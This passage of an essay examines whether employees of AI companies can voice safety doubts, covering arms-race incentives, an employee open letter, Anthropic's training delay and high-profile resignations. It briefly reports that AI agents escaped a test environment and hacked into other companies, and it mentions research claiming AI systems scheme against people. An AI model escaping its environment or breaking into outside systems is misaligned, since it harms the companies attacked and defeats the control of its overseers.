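One reader answered that the people running AI companies mostly want power, which isn't the same as taking responsibility for the world. The reader suggested that people who feel responsible for a problem stay with it long after others give up, often turning down money and prestige, while people who want power switch to whatever cause is fashionable and work with whoever can give them power. Another reader pointed out that Yudkowsky has often urged people to keep to moral rules when the stakes are high, and that any founder might fight his own dismissal. Wei Dai replied to the first reader that Yudkowsky himself had proposed building an AI to make the world safe, and that if the man who named the ideal misapplied it, others probably will too.

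Wei Dai's claim is hard to test, partly because it covers people who have never read Yudkowsky. Money, competition and a wish to save the world would all lead a company to keep building, so the race is poor evidence for any one of them. A company's founding is more informative, because a new company has no lead to defend. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic in 2021. According to several former employees, they left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Harry reasons in much the same way about McGonagall. But some of those former employees also mentioned personal conflicts between Altman and Dario Amodei, who became Anthropic's chief executive, and the hope of getting rich can motivate a founder from the start.

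Once several companies are racing, competition may be enough to keep them going. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the simple arms-race game that Katja Grace used. If the rival holds back, a player gains 7 units by building and nothing by holding back. If the rival builds, the player loses 2 units by building and 10 by holding back. Each player therefore does better by building, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither built. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation. Players in this position don't need heroic motives to keep building, and they have good reason to want somebody to stop everyone at once.

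The ideal could still make the trap worse. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said it sometimes felt as if there was "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. A company that sees itself as the careful one has an extra reason to stay in front, and may exaggerate how reckless its rivals are. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and this was his impression, but it illustrates the reasoning Wei Dai has in mind better than the companies' finances could.

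### Is there time for outside review?

People who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time for outside criticism. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that this has happened among safety researchers, who increasingly work at companies and non-profits rather than universities and often publish without waiting for peer review. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center and used to work at OpenAI, said someone with a two-year timeline might think, "We can’t be standing around writing." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields.

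Both men know the field well, but neither described a project that had skipped review because of a deadline. Hilton was imagining what someone might think. Hobbhahn's complaint would apply equally to a researcher who expects AGI in 2060, because models change so quickly. Machine-learning researchers of every opinion also now post their papers online first. In 2023 David Krueger, now an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities tended to give for avoiding the usual conferences and journals. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that they were too busy. Of these reasons, only being too busy could easily come from short timelines.

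Short timelines are also a weak reason to skip review. A researcher can post a paper online, submit it to a conference, and keep working while the reviewers read it. Writing for outside readers and responding to reviewers may take her a few extra weeks. Kwa's team at MIRI lost more time than that by talking to Shlegeris so late.

Transformer has better evidence that the field is close-knit. Safety researchers in the Bay Area often have friends, partners and former colleagues at the companies whose work they are supposed to check, and a small circle of donors pays for much of the research. One of the largest, Coefficient Giving, is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses. The article quotes a paper about claims that AI systems scheme against people. The paper warns of "groupthink" because most of the papers making those claims come from a small, overlapping set of authors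 who think AGI may be near. It compares this with ape-language research 50 years ago, when insular groups of scientists found what they were hoping to find.

Yet researchers in the field criticise its popular ideas. Many newcomers have taken up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network do. In an article, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called this interest "misguided" and blamed it on the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grant-makers. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its own work on the method in the week the article appeared.

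A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through drafts for anything unflattering, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on". This reason for silence has little to do with deadlines. An outsider looking for suppressed papers would not find the ones that researchers had decided not to write.

The worry about newcomers predates the present race. *Please Don't Throw Your Mind Away* (2023), by the LessWrong writer TsviBT, warned against giving up open-ended thinking for the sake of the cause. Salamon had met people facing that choice who wondered whether they could still study history for fun. TsviBT was offering advice and had not surveyed anyone, but the temptation has probably grown. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in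 three years, and Transformer reports that getting in is now nearly as hard as getting into Harvard. Applicants have an obvious reason to work on whatever the mentors already study, whether or not they think time is short.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, reproduces the text. The signers wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They said no company could easily slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to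 develop ways to pace the work, though they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

MIRI had thought for years that a halt was politically hopeless, and Grace complained in 2022 that people dismissed the whole subject of slowing down. By July 2026, more than a thousand employees of advanced AI developers were willing to discuss it in public, so any earlier taboo was gone.

The letter is much weaker evidence that employees will contradict their employers. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it, and their companies endorsed it. Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss, and some may have signed because he had. By one outsider's rough count that evening, about 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google's AI operations. Amodei's example could explain some of the difference, but Anthropic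 also hired mostly people who already worried about AI in its early days.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of the letter's signers on the first day. Nearly a quarter of them, 267 people, had withheld their names, although the letter's requests were modest and several of the industry's most powerful people had signed. They may have feared their managers or wanted to avoid journalists and angry strangers.

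Seventy signers added comments, and a few were much blunter than the letter. A Google employee wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". A manager at Anthropic wrote that the industry was trying to build things smarter than people without knowing how to control them, which was "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Both gave their names. Another Google engineer hoped that people at different companies, and in China and the United States, would discover how many others also wanted to slow down. Knowing this could help with the problem secrecy may have caused at MIRI, where a researcher with doubts could not easily find out who shared them.

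Nate Soares of MIRI thought the letter was decent by the standards of 2024 but still too soft. He complained that signers could use "emerging risks" to mean human extinction while readers took it to mean hacking. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was ambiguous, but thought this was deliberate and right, because a stronger letter would have had fewer signatures. If so, the signatures don't show how many people would have supported a stronger letter.

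A letter that opposes what an employer seems to want is better evidence of independence. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI. The companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had refused. But the letter was about military use of AI, so someone could sign it while fully supporting the race to build more powerful systems.

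### What Anthropic has given up

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower development of the most advanced AI. He questioned the strategy of the whole industry, including his own company, but like Soares in 2017 he already set that company's strategy and risked little by questioning it. According to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), he discussed a coordinated pause between countries but thought it would be hard to achieve soon, and he distinguished slowing down from ending training. Anthropic released improved versions of its most advanced models on 9 November.

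Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to give the company time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what people intend. He added that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be nearly half of a three-month gap.

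This is some evidence that Anthropic will accept a loss for the sake of safety, as a company that felt responsible for the outcome should. But protecting a valuable model from theft is also good business, and Amodei himself gave the explanation, less than two weeks after Anthropic first sold shares to the public. He still called halting progress "infeasible and undesirable".

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model for research on more capable ones. That is longer than Thiokol's engineers had to prepare their case against launching Challenger. The wait will help people with doubts only if someone who finds a problem can extend it without having to prove that going ahead would be disastrous.

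### Those who left and those who stayed

Coxon resigned on 8 September, four days before Amodei's first essay. In Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he says that AI developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. He adds that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language for the press.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains his argument that researchers see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. He did not call the companies' safety work fake. Researchers who reason this way still have doubts, and may be open about them with colleagues, but they have an argument for setting them aside.

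Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before he would have received his first shares in the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). He kept his shares in OpenAI, where he had worked before. Most other researchers who resigned over safety had been at their companies for years and presumably had their shares already. Coxon had signed the July letter under his own name while he was still at Anthropic. He made his far harsher statement only after he had resigned and no longer had a job to lose, either because he had not felt free to make it earlier or because the summer's hacking incidents had alarmed him further.

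Rotblat had to give a false reason for leaving Los Alamos, so his colleagues could not learn from his decision. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, and two of his former colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, answered it publicly. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on overseeing advanced AI, said that more senior employees tended to be more concerned.

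Hubinger's reply is better evidence of freedom to speak at Anthropic than Coxon's resignation, because Hubinger still worked there. It suggests that employees need little courage to say that AI might kill everyone. It is not evidence that they can as easily say Anthropic should therefore stop, because Hubinger did not say that. He wrote that he believed the company was trying its best.

Safety researchers now disagree bitterly in public about whether Anthropic, one of their main allies, is a danger, even if they are as close-knit as Transformer describes. On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is the company most likely to get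 everyone killed.

### Critics without names

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported in late November on disagreements inside the two companies that more than two dozen sources had described to Axios. Some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. So at least some employees are questioning their companies' basic strategy while the companies could still change it.

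The report does not name the employees, which doesn't show that their managers punish dissent. People who discuss unreleased products with a journalist have reason to hide their identity even if they can argue freely at work. But Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models* adds that several employees thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and feared they would put profit ahead of safety. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's remark about senior staff, unless the executives are frightened but still believe that their own company has to continue, which could easily look out of touch to an employee who wants to stop.

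Money may also make open criticism harder from now on. Anthropic employees who own shares can now watch the price every day. The shares fell below their original sale price for the first time in early trading on the day Axios published its report, though other news may have caused the fall. The company's staff has grown to more than 5,000, and five people familiar with it, three of them former employees, told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. A spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting safety first, and might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

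None of these accounts measures how safe it is to disagree inside an AI company. Most of the critics were senior, had already left or withheld their names, so we hear least from junior employees who have doubts and stay. Anthropic says it has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could ask staff in confidence, as Amnesty's consultants did, whether they feel able to challenge the status quo. They could then ask whether staff think the company should train its next model.
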